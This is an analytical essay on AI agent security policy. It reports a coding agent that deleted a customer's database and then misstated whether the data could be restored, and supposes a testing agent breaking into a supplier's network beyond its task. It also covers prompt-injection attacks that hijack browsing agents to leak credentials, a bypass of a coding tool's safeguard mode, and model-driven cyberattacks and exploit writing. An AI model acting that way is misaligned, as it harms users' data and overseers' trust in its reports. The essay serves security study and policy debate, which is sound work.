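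Companies can also change which measures they publish. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic dropped its figure for direct prompt injection, in which the user types the attack, because attacks hidden in outside material matter more to businesses. The reason is sensible, but the change makes it harder to see whether the models are improving. A standard could require developers to keep publishing the old measure alongside the new one for a year.

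### The advantage of not measuring

Buyers are too trusting of companies that stay silent about safety. If buyers assumed that a silent company had something to hide, the safest company would, in theory, publish its results to stand out, then the next safest, until only the worst stayed silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player knew a number and could reveal it or stay silent. Players tended to hide low numbers, and those guessing the numbers were too optimistic about what silence meant.

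AI developers have an additional excuse for not disclosing a failure rate, because they may honestly not know it. Journalists could quote a 78.6% failure rate from Anthropic's detailed card, but Google's card contained nothing similar. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but does not prescribe particular tests, so a company that runs fewer tests has fewer bad results to report. A disclosure duty therefore needs to be paired with a duty to measure, or it may penalise the developers that investigate most thoroughly.

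### Reports that end without a fix

Outside researchers find many hazards that developers do not announce. In June 2026 the security company LayerX described a weakness that let it obtain login credentials through six AI browsers and browser plugins. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Anthropic attempted a fix that LayerX considered unsuccessful, Perplexity closed LayerX's report without acting, and three smaller companies did not reply.

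A company may also close a report because it regards the behaviour as intended, or as something other than a security flaw. In 2025, for example, the security company FireTail reported a way to mislead Google's Gemini, and Google classed it as social engineering. Such a decision can be reasonable when nobody can separate the behaviour from the function. But users then face a danger that the company knows about, does not plan to fix and may never disclose.

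Vulnerability databases only partly fill this gap. The best-known one, CVE, gives each publicly known flaw a number. A flaw can qualify even if no patch exists, as long as someone could use it to violate a product's explicit or implicit security policy and cause harm. However, CVE authorises many large companies to number flaws in their own products, so the company often decides first whether a flaw qualifies. A researcher who disagrees can appeal, and another authority may issue a number despite the company's objection. CVE can then mark the entry as disputed.

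CVE also works better for particular flaws than for a weakness that every version shares. In 2025 Microsoft issued a CVE number for a prompt injection attack that could leak data from its 365 Copilot assistant, and blocked the attack through a change on its own servers. The entry records the attack that Microsoft blocked, but not the general risk of prompt injection, which remained. A companion catalogue of weakness types, CWE, has an entry for prompt injection but does not list every product prone to it.

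A reporting duty could require developers to record each credible report and explain why they closed it. If they decided not to fix the problem, they would publish the affected features, the possible harm and any precautions. They could group reports with the same cause, so that a thousand variations of prompt injection would produce one regularly updated entry.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already includes a limited disclosure duty, which applies from 11 September 2026. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include a "susceptibility" that someone can exploit. Manufacturers must alert the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting one, and must inform affected users. A manufacturer probably could not avoid this duty by calling the behaviour intended. But the duty starts only with a real attack, so a researcher's demonstration would not trigger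 it.

Disclosure can also help attackers. An overall success rate does not reveal how an attack works, but a breakdown by feature shows criminals which features are easiest to attack. For a browser this adds little risk, because criminals can buy the product and test it themselves. The danger is greater in biology, where details of a failed safeguard could save an attacker months of work. SB 53 lets developers remove information to protect public safety, cybersecurity or trade secrets. They must describe and justify what they removed as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Regulators should see such details even when the public can't, since a company could otherwise use security as an excuse to hide poor results.

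### Why disclosure often fails

Most people do not read what companies disclose. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. At two minutes a page, Anthropic's 212-page card would take about seven hours to read.

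In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that clearer writing would not be enough to fix mandated disclosure. People face too many disclosures to study them all, and often lack the background to use the ones they do read. Legislators keep adding more because a disclosure law costs little and hardly anyone objects to it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would largely give up on mandated disclosure as a way to protect consumers.

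*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It finds that disclosure works when people receive the information as they make a decision, in a form they can understand and compare, and have a better option to choose. The company must then notice that it is losing customers and be able to improve. If any of these steps fails, the company has little reason to change.

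Restaurant hygiene grades appear to meet these conditions, but even this favourite example is weak evidence that disclosure improves health. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade in 1998, so a diner could see a C on one restaurant's door and choose one with an A. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose and that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found the same apparent fall in nearby counties that had not changed their grading, and traced it to the end of a large salmonella outbreak.

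AI agents currently meet few of these conditions. Users can't compare the published figures, and someone who rejects one browsing agent will find the same hazard in the next. Organisations can make better use of disclosure because they employ specialists, buy in large quantities and can ask for test results before they sign. Disclosure to them probably does more good than another warning on a consumer's screen, and consumers also benefit if the supplier improves the product for everyone.

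Warnings can even make a company less careful. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help other people estimate the value of coins in a jar. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. A developer that has published a warning may similarly feel that users have accepted the danger.

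Users often can't act on such a warning. VentureBeat quotes Willison's objection to telling ordinary people to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Yet if no safer design exists, as with the grocery agent, an adequate warning may defeat an injured user's claim. Lawmakers who want disclosure without this effect would have to specify that a warning alone does not release the developer from liability.

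## Can the hazard be separated from the function? Evidence from browsing agents

If attacks on browsing agents succeeded rarely enough, companies could handle prompt injection the way banks handle card fraud. Banks keep issuing cards even though thieves copy some of them, and they watch for fraud, refund customers and treat the losses as a cost of business. If attacks were that rare, many of the restrictions that security agencies recommend would cost more than they saved.

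Sceptics doubt that agents will ever reach that point. They cite the NCSC's argument that a language model has no internal boundary between instructions and data, and add that browsing exposes this weakness more than most uses do. Anthropic, which sells a browsing agent, says that any web page, advertisement or embedded document may carry hostile instructions, and that agents can do many things an attacker might want, such as fill in forms and download files. A single malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes could hijack every agent that summarises it. Training may make a working attack harder to find, but sceptics expect attackers to keep looking until they find one.

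Optimists accept this account of how models work but think a guarantee is the wrong standard. What matters is how often an attack gets through after the developer has trained the model, screened what it reads and checked what it does. Each layer only has to catch most of what the others miss. If a model obeys 4% of attacks, a filter on incoming text misses 5% of those, and a check on outgoing actions misses 5% of the remainder, the share that succeeds is

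0.04 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. If the attacks that get past the filter also tend to look harmless to the second check, so that it misses half of them, the share rises to 1 in 1,000.

The two sides therefore agree on a good deal. Their dispute is about whether a determined attacker can push the number back up.

### Anthropic's browser test

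In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported a test in 129 browser environments that it had kept out of the model's training. Professional testers got ten attempts at an attack in each environment, and a program checked whether the attack had worked. Anthropic chose environments where the agent always saw the hostile text. It ran the models in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, first without added safeguards and then with all of them.

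The table gives the results with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, both safeguard layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

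The first layer consists of small detectors, which Anthropic calls probes. They inspect incoming material, such as the text of a web page, and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. The second layer is a classifier that examines outgoing actions and blocks those that could be dangerous. If a hotel's page carried hidden text telling the agent to forward the user's mail, the probes might flag the text. If they missed it and the model obeyed, the classifier could still block the forwarding. Anthropic calls the combination auto mode. Cowork always runs the probes, so no customer uses it with the safeguards fully off.

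These results are good evidence that safeguards outside the model work. Nearly a third of the attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards (about 400 of 1,290), while one succeeded with auto mode on. Training also helped, since the success rate against Opus 5 without safeguards was about an eighth of the rate against Opus 4.8.

More capable models were not necessarily safer. Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts because of its hacking skill, did almost as badly as Opus 4.8 on its own, while the less powerful Sonnet 5 did best. The gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 is smaller when measured by the number of scenarios breached. Attackers succeeded four times as often against Opus 5, but they breached 11 scenarios with Opus 5 and 9 with Sonnet 5. Once they had found a weak spot in Opus 5, they could usually exploit it in several out of ten attempts.

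The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* has an optimistic headline but notes that the zero result holds only with auto mode turned on.

Anthropic did not report, with its browser results, how many ordinary tasks the agent completed with auto mode on or how often the classifier blocked a harmless action. CaMeL, the design in which the agent plans before it reads, stopped every attack in some tests but lost a large share of its usefulness when its strict policies were on. A test can show that a developer has separated the hazard from the function only if it measures both on the same product with the same settings.

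### What zero in 129 shows

Even a perfect score on 129 scenarios leaves room for a fair number of successful attacks. Treat the scenarios as random draws from all the attacks that agents will meet, and let *p* be the share that would succeed. The chance of seeing no breach in the test is

(1 − *p*)^129

which falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 0.023

The test rules out, with 95% confidence, a true rate above about 2.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios gives a quick approximation of this limit.

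Using all 1,290 attempts to claim a limit of 0.23% would be wrong because ten attempts in the same environment share a page and task. If the first nine fail, the tenth probably will too.

In the earlier example, 100 of 10 million daily sessions met an attack. If 2.3% of those attacks succeeded, attackers would compromise about 840 sessions a year. Anthropic's result is consistent with that number and with zero. Testers would need about 30,000 scenarios without a breach to establish, with the same confidence, that fewer than 1 attack in 10,000 succeeds.

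The assumption of random draws is the weaker part of the argument. Anthropic picked the environments, and its choices probably biased the result in both directions. The tested agents always saw the hostile text, which real agents will often miss. But criminals look for attacks that work rather than drawing them at random. The result sets no upper limit for attacks unlike any the testers tried.

### Fixed tests and adaptive ones

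A fixed test runs the same list of attacks against each model. It is easy to run and makes models easy to compare, but it becomes less informative as developers learn what is on the list and train their models to resist similar attacks. After its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, Anthropic stopped reporting one benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

An adaptive test, in which the attacker learns from each attempt, is a better guide to what a serious criminal could do, but its result depends heavily on the tester's skill, time and budget, so it is harder to compare across companies or years. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) showed how much the choice of test can matter. The researchers designed attacks for each of twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of the defences, more than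 90% of the attacks succeeded.

Many tests fall between the two kinds, because the tester adapts an attack to an older model and then replays it against a newer one. In July, Anthropic described its browser test as adaptive. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic explained that testers had generated the browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them to later models. With auto mode on, attackers breached none of this version's 110 environments against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and one against Fable 5. The test is a useful check on whether old attacks still work, but it is much weaker evidence of what the same testers could do with a few weeks to study auto mode itself.

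Anthropic's coding tests come closer to an answer because the published results cover the same model against two attackers of different strength. Both attackers were versions of Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. In each of 40 coding scenarios, Shade had 200 attempts to mislead an agent through the material it read. The table shows Opus 5's results with extended thinking.

| Test of Opus 5 | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios breached, no probes | Successful attempts, probes on | Scenarios breached, probes on |
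|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Shade, July | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Original Shade, September | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade, September | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

In the first row, only about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, but they were spread across a third of the scenarios.

The last row is the sceptics' best evidence. Gray Swan trained the new attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in nine in ten attempts against a model that had resisted more than 99% in July. The probes stopped most of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but they did not fully protect any scenario.

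Anthropic reasonably regards this as a stress test rather than a forecast. Shade had practised on the same 40 scenarios, while a real attacker rarely knows how the victim has set up the agent and risks being noticed over 200 attempts. The test included the probes but not the classifier that checks actions, so it does not show how the full combination would have performed. The result also cannot be applied to browsing, where the material and the available actions differ. Still, it shows that a rate near zero can reflect the attacker's limits as much as the model's strength.

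A human attacker can sometimes do better than an automated one. In August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way past auto mode in Anthropic's coding tool. Rehberger says the method works 80% of the time.

### When one safeguard weakens another

The September tests also revealed a problem with a safeguard. Fable 5.1 hands requests that look like hacking or dangerous biology to an older model, as the section on access described, and the older models are easier to hijack. This protection against malicious users can therefore make things worse for an honest user whose agent has just read a malicious page.

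In the browser test without probes, 29 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. Of these, 21 came after a handover to an older model, although only 16% of all attempts involved a handover. In the coding test, the stronger Shade attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts on Fable 5.1, and every success came through the older model. It failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

Optimists can take that last number as a sign that training is working, since the same attacker had overwhelmed Opus 5 a model generation earlier. They might naturally expect the next models to do better still.

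That expectation may be premature. Fable 5.1 handed the older model the requests that looked most like attacks, so those it kept may have been easier to resist. Gray Swan had also trained Shade on earlier Claude models, which gave Shade an advantage against the older model. The effect did not appear on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, where attacks succeeded about equally rarely whichever model answered. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

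### Progress, and where it stops

That separate benchmark allows a comparison between developers. Gray Swan built it with British and American government institutes and several AI companies, using attacks that people submitted in public competitions. The July version replayed 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and control of a computer screen. Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark, the best model from outside Anthropic, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's models ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection, while the others ran as their developers offer them to the public, which may include extra protection.

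A tenfold gap suggests that developers can greatly reduce this hazard, and that some have done much less than they could. The exact figures are less stable. By September, Gray Swan's benchmark had grown to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, and the figure for Opus 5 had risen from 2.0% to 4.8%. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0%, and the best competitor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2%. Most other competitors scored between 24% and 53%.

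Over a longer period, the improvement is large. In a Gray Swan test in late 2025, a single very strong attack had a 4.7% chance of success against Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The chance rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance, those figures would have been 38% and 99%, so some scenarios were probably much harder to breach than others. VentureBeat reported that when Opus 4.6 operated a screen in February 2026, attackers eventually breached 57.1% of scenarios even with safeguards on. In July, attackers breached 1 of 14 scenarios in a similar test of Opus 5 with 200 attempts per scenario.

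A new model can resist prompt injection better in some ways and worse in others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model, released in September, as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The model's system card adds that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow certain malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies text that users paste in themselves as the weak point.

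Pasted text is a hard case for any model. The software around an agent can identify a fetched web page as outside content, but when a user pastes in a supplier's email, the supplier's words arrive as part of the user's own message. The user may want the agent to follow the email's instructions or only to summarise them. A model that ignored all instructions in pasted text would fail the many people who paste in a list of tasks and expect the agent to do them.

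### Seven browsers and the walls between websites

Attack rates measure how often an attacker can mislead the agent, but not how much the attacker can then reach, which depends on the browser around the model. Ordinary browsers limit the damage with the *same-origin policy*, a rule that stops one website from reading or changing what another has loaded. If a user has their bank open in one tab and a criminal's page in the next, the criminal's page can't read the balance.

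An agent that works for the user may need to see both. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined how seven AI browsers deal with this. In January and February 2026 they built test websites, asked each agent to summarise pages, answer questions and fill in forms, and recorded what it could read and do. The table shows two of their results.

| Browser | Reads content embedded from another site | Types into a page when the user asks |
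|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, in Agent Mode | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No |

The four browsers that can act on a page are also the four that can read across the barrier between sites. If an attacker misleads one of these agents, the agent can carry information from one site to another, which the attacker's page could not do by itself. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that the barrier is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Firefox had the most cautious design. Its agent received the page's text only when the user pressed a button to summarise it, and could not act on the page afterwards. This is much safer, but it means the agent cannot do tasks such as booking a train ticket.

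The study provides little evidence about how often attacks succeed. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated data theft only on Atlas. For the other three browsers, they showed that the necessary conditions existed, but they had no working prompt injection and did not try to develop a sophisticated one. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. The browsers have also changed since February. A better-trained model would make the first step of an attack harder, but it would not restore the barrier that the browsing agent removed.

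Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reaches a similar diagnosis, naming inadequate isolation as the root cause of attacks on several AI browsers. The results of these attacks ranged from false information to data leaking between sites. In June 2026, the LayerX test described earlier caused six AI browsers and plugins to leak login credentials.

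If poor isolation is part of the cause, part of the hazard may be a defect after all. Browser makers faced a similar problem when they ran all web pages in a single process. They later separated the pages, first by tab and then by site, so that a hostile page could do less harm. This broke some features, which had to be redesigned. One was searching for a word on a page that contains material from several sites, which users can still do with the added protection.

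Roesner and Kohlbrenner propose something similar for agents. A browser could run a separate agent for each site, track where every piece of information came from, and reserve certain sensitive actions for the user. Google and Anthropic have taken partial steps. Google limits its agent to sites related to the task, although it is unclear how well its method for choosing those sites withstands hostile text. Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from some sensitive sites, such as banks, which protects users' accounts there but also prevents the agent from doing useful work on those sites.

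Isolation would work better for tasks confined to one site, such as filling in a form, because the agent doesn't need to see the user's other tabs. It would be harder to apply when an agent compares three hotels with the dates in a calendar, since the agent has to combine information from four sources and somebody must decide which information may pass between them. Requests in natural language make that decision harder because people rarely say in advance which sites a request will involve.

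Even perfect resistance to planted instructions would not remove one of the dangers the study describes. Some agents remember what they have read and mix it into later answers. Such an agent might recognise a fake bank site when it visits, yet later repeat the site's contact details as if they were the bank's. It would have made this mistake without following any planted instruction, by believing the wrong page, as people also do.

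Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise users to avoid AI browsers for now. The headline of Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn* comes from a statement by Kohlbrenner. Their advice is reasonable for someone who would connect a bank account or a work mailbox, but it seems too strict for someone who uses a logged-out agent to compare bicycle prices, since an attacker who hijacked it would find little worth stealing.

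### Losses outside the laboratory

These tests show what skilled attackers can do when asked to try. Neither Anthropic's test results nor the Washington study includes an estimate of how much money or data criminals have taken from ordinary users of browsing agents.

A lack of reported thefts would be only mildly reassuring. A hijacked agent acts through the user's own login, so the bank's records may look as if the customer made the payment. The victim may never connect the loss with a page the agent read a week earlier. Criminals may also find it cheaper for now to deceive people directly, but that could change quickly as more people give agents access to valuable accounts, even if the models stay the same.

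The comparison with card fraud is weakest here. Banks can tolerate fraud because they know roughly how many payments are fraudulent and can often reverse them. Nobody can estimate the risk of browsing agents as confidently without knowing how many attacks occur and how many succeed. A leaked medical record also cannot be taken back, as a fraudulent payment often can.

### What would settle the question

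The most informative test would let outsiders attack the product customers use, with every safeguard on, and pay them well for each success. They would need months rather than days, and permission to adapt their attacks. The developer would report how many people took part, how long they needed and how many ordinary tasks the agent completed under the same settings. Anthropic has run live bounties on earlier models and was still setting up one for Opus 5 when it published the July system card.

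Such a test would have to be repeated, because products change faster than test reports. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two months after Opus 5, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed seven weeks later. Developers would also need to publish figures from real use, such as the number of confirmed hijackings per million sessions and the resulting losses.

Sceptics should change their minds if well-paid attackers keep failing over several releases, the agent stays useful, and confirmed losses remain small as people connect more valuable accounts. Prompt injection would then be as manageable as card fraud, even without a guarantee of preventing it. Optimists should reconsider if each stronger attacker raises the attack success rate again, as the new version of Shade did in September.

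The evidence so far suggests that the hazard can be separated from the function for attacks that developers have already seen, but not for attacks designed for a particular target. A low published attack success rate is therefore a fair reason to let an agent read the news or fill a shopping basket. An agent that both reads strangers' messages and moves money also needs a limit that holds when the model is fooled.

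## Does limiting access reduce harm? Evidence from code execution

Suppose a hospital has a coding agent maintain its appointment system. A criminal with a stolen login could use the agent to copy patients' records. An honest engineer could ask it to delete old files, and it might also delete next week's appointments. A security tester could ask it to check the hospital's defences, and it might break into a supplier's network because it found a way in.

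The criminal's case is misuse, the lost appointments are a mistake, and the break-in at the supplier is recklessness, because the agent pursues a legitimate task by harmful means. Vetting users helps only against misuse, since the engineer and the tester would pass any check of their identity or qualifications.

People disagree about whether limiting access gives defenders a useful head start, even against misuse. In June, Uren (2026) argued in Lawfare that open-weight models were improving so fast that the debate over restricting Mythos was moot.

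### Attackers already use coding agents

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Three months later, it announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. Anthropic attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded with a few. Anthropic estimated that its model did 80% to 90% of the work, although the model sometimes invented login details that did not work.

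Misuse has continued since. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations, from hacking to fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Such reports include only the misuse that a developer noticed, so they cannot show how much it missed.

In the 2025 attacks, the intruders used products that almost anyone could buy, and Anthropic stopped them by monitoring its users' activity and closing the attackers' accounts. This is stronger evidence for monitoring users than for vetting them. Neither works against attackers who run a model on their own computers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (August 2026) reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents.

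Outside testers have also partly defeated the safeguards on released models, so a hosted model will still help some attackers.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

An attacker can do little with a flaw in a program without an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to steal data or take control. Anthropic's policy for Opus 5, which allows searching source code for flaws but not writing exploits, makes sense only if the two skills are separable.

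Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports several tests of finding and exploiting software flaws, all with the safeguards turned off. One test used open-source programs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously checks such software for faults. The models worked from about 830 starting points across 228 projects, with no hints about where a flaw might be. They earned partial credit for causing a memory-related crash and full marks for taking control of the program.

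Another test used an old version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic gave the models crashes that an earlier model had discovered, so they did not have to find any themselves. They had five tries at each of 50 types of crash, or 250 trials in all.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs: at least a crash | 38.5% of targets | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source programs: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
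| Firefox: at least partial progress | 68.8% of trials | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: complete exploits | 8.8% of trials | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Chrome's JavaScript engine: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |

Opus 5 found flaws in open-source programs almost exactly as often as Mythos 5, but produced less than a third as many complete exploits. Even Mythos 5 took full control of only about 2% of the targets it could crash. Both models did far better on Firefox, where they started from known crashes and the test left out some of the browser's outer defences.

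These results partly support Anthropic's policy. A maintainer can often repair a flaw without writing an exploit, but an attacker can't do much with a list of flaws without one. Allowing searches for flaws while blocking exploit writing should therefore help defenders more than attackers.

But the advantage may not last. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of Firefox trials that ended in a complete exploit rose from 8.8% to 52.4%, although Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. As models improve, their limitations provide less protection, so the policy depends more on the classifier that is supposed to stop them. An attacker can also split the work, using Opus 5 to find a flaw and an open-weight model to exploit it.

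Blocking exploits also hinders defenders, because a working exploit is the best proof that a flaw is real. Without one, a maintainer may spend hours investigating a false alarm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an independent research group, suggests that Mythos Preview raised few false alarms partly because it was so good at writing exploits.

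Many real break-ins don't need a new exploit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks with common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. Opus 5 completed one attack from start to finish in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as Mythos 5, and AISI judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected networks once they were inside. The simulated networks had no human defenders, which made the task easier than a real attack. Still, a safeguard that blocked only the writing of new exploits would miss this kind of attack, so Anthropic's classifiers also have to detect activities such as stealing data and spreading ransomware.

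### What a blocked attacker can use instead

Limiting access to a model prevents harm only to the extent that attackers' other tools are worse. AISI measures this gap by giving open-weight and closed models the same hacking tasks, finding the closed model that an open-weight one matches, and counting the months between their release dates.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applied this method in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Epoch AI, 2026) combined many hacking benchmarks and reached a similar estimate.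 By then, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3.

Open-weight models lag by less in AI overall than in hacking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the overall lag at 93 days on 3 December, so a policymaker who used that figure for hacking would underestimate the time available before open-weight models catch up.

Open-weight models can make up for some of their weakness by being cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. For the price of ten attempts with Claude, an attacker could make more than 700 with DeepSeek. Extra attempts help if the model occasionally succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

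Unrestricted models have since reached the level to which Anthropic was limiting access in the spring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with better defences. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, released the weights in November, seven months after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners and five months after it released Mythos 5. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking data before the release. If so, the reduction was not enough to keep the model below Mythos 5 on these tests.

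Uren was therefore right that the restriction would be temporary, but seven months is long enough to matter. Open-weight models also still lagged at developing attacks, the hardest part of the work. In August, eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Mythos 5 at finding known flaws, but completed only 130 attack-development tasks in a six-hour test, compared with 247 for Mythos 5. An attacker who could not get Mythos 5 would have lost about half of what it offered, but gating would not have prevented harm that the attacker could do with GLM-5.3.

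### What defenders did with the time

Epoch AI's June review found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. This lead was a good reason to restrict it. It was less clear whether the model was much better at finding flaws, the skill defenders most needed from it.

Defenders certainly found more flaws. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 3.6 times as many serious ones as in an average month of 2025. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its model, Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on running them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

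Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly a month, and that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. According to Anthropic figures quoted in a message on the security site Openwall (2026), the company knew at the time of 97 repairs among the 1,596 flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down so they could keep up.

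By early November, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 of them as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The number of fixes had grown by about five a week since May. In the last two months covered, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, also says that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner.

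These figures leave out much of the benefit because, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing*, the record covers only open-source software. It omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Large companies with paid security teams have probably repaired a much higher share of flaws than volunteers have, but outsiders can't check this. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier criticises Anthropic for asking people to trust results whose details it won't release.

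The slow repairs weaken the argument for longer restrictions. Suppose a project has 1,000 known flaws and repairs 10 a month. It would repair 70 during seven months of restricted access, and doubling the delay would add only 70 more. If it could repair 100 a month, it would repair 700 in the same seven months. A developer can't double the delay by itself, because the length of the delay depends on how fast competitors improve, but paying maintainers can speed up repairs.

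A repair can even create a temporary danger. Firefox is open source, so its developers may publish a repair before the update reaches users, and the repair reveals where the flaw was. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such repairs into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Users therefore remain at risk until they install the update, and access limits on closed models do not stop someone from using GLM-5.3 in the meantime.

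### The price of blocking defenders

Safeguards against misuse also slow defenders. Anthropic compared the safeguards on Opus 5 and Fable 5 using a sample of real cybersecurity conversations that another model had classified as purely defensive, such as fixing known flaws or responding to a break-in. Opus 5's safeguards blocked significantly less of this work. On a separate set of harmful requests, they caught nearly as many as Fable 5's did.

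Some of Fable 5's blocking had apparently slowed defenders without stopping many attacks. The comparison is limited because a grading model can judge the content of a conversation but not the user's intentions. The comparison also doesn't measure the value of the blocked work. A programmer who has to rephrase a request loses a few minutes, but a hospital that can't analyse malware during an attack may lose a day of appointments.

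Even with full access, defenders need skilled people. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that about 30% of the flaws AI models flagged at the security company Palo Alto Networks were false alarms, although the rate fell as the models learned about the company's software. A small organisation may pass verification and still have nobody who can tell real flaws from false alarms.

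### Honest users and lost data

No scheme for restricting who can use coding agents would have prevented their best-known mistakes. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a legitimate customer's database, then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating the databases that programmers experiment on from the ones that customers depend on.

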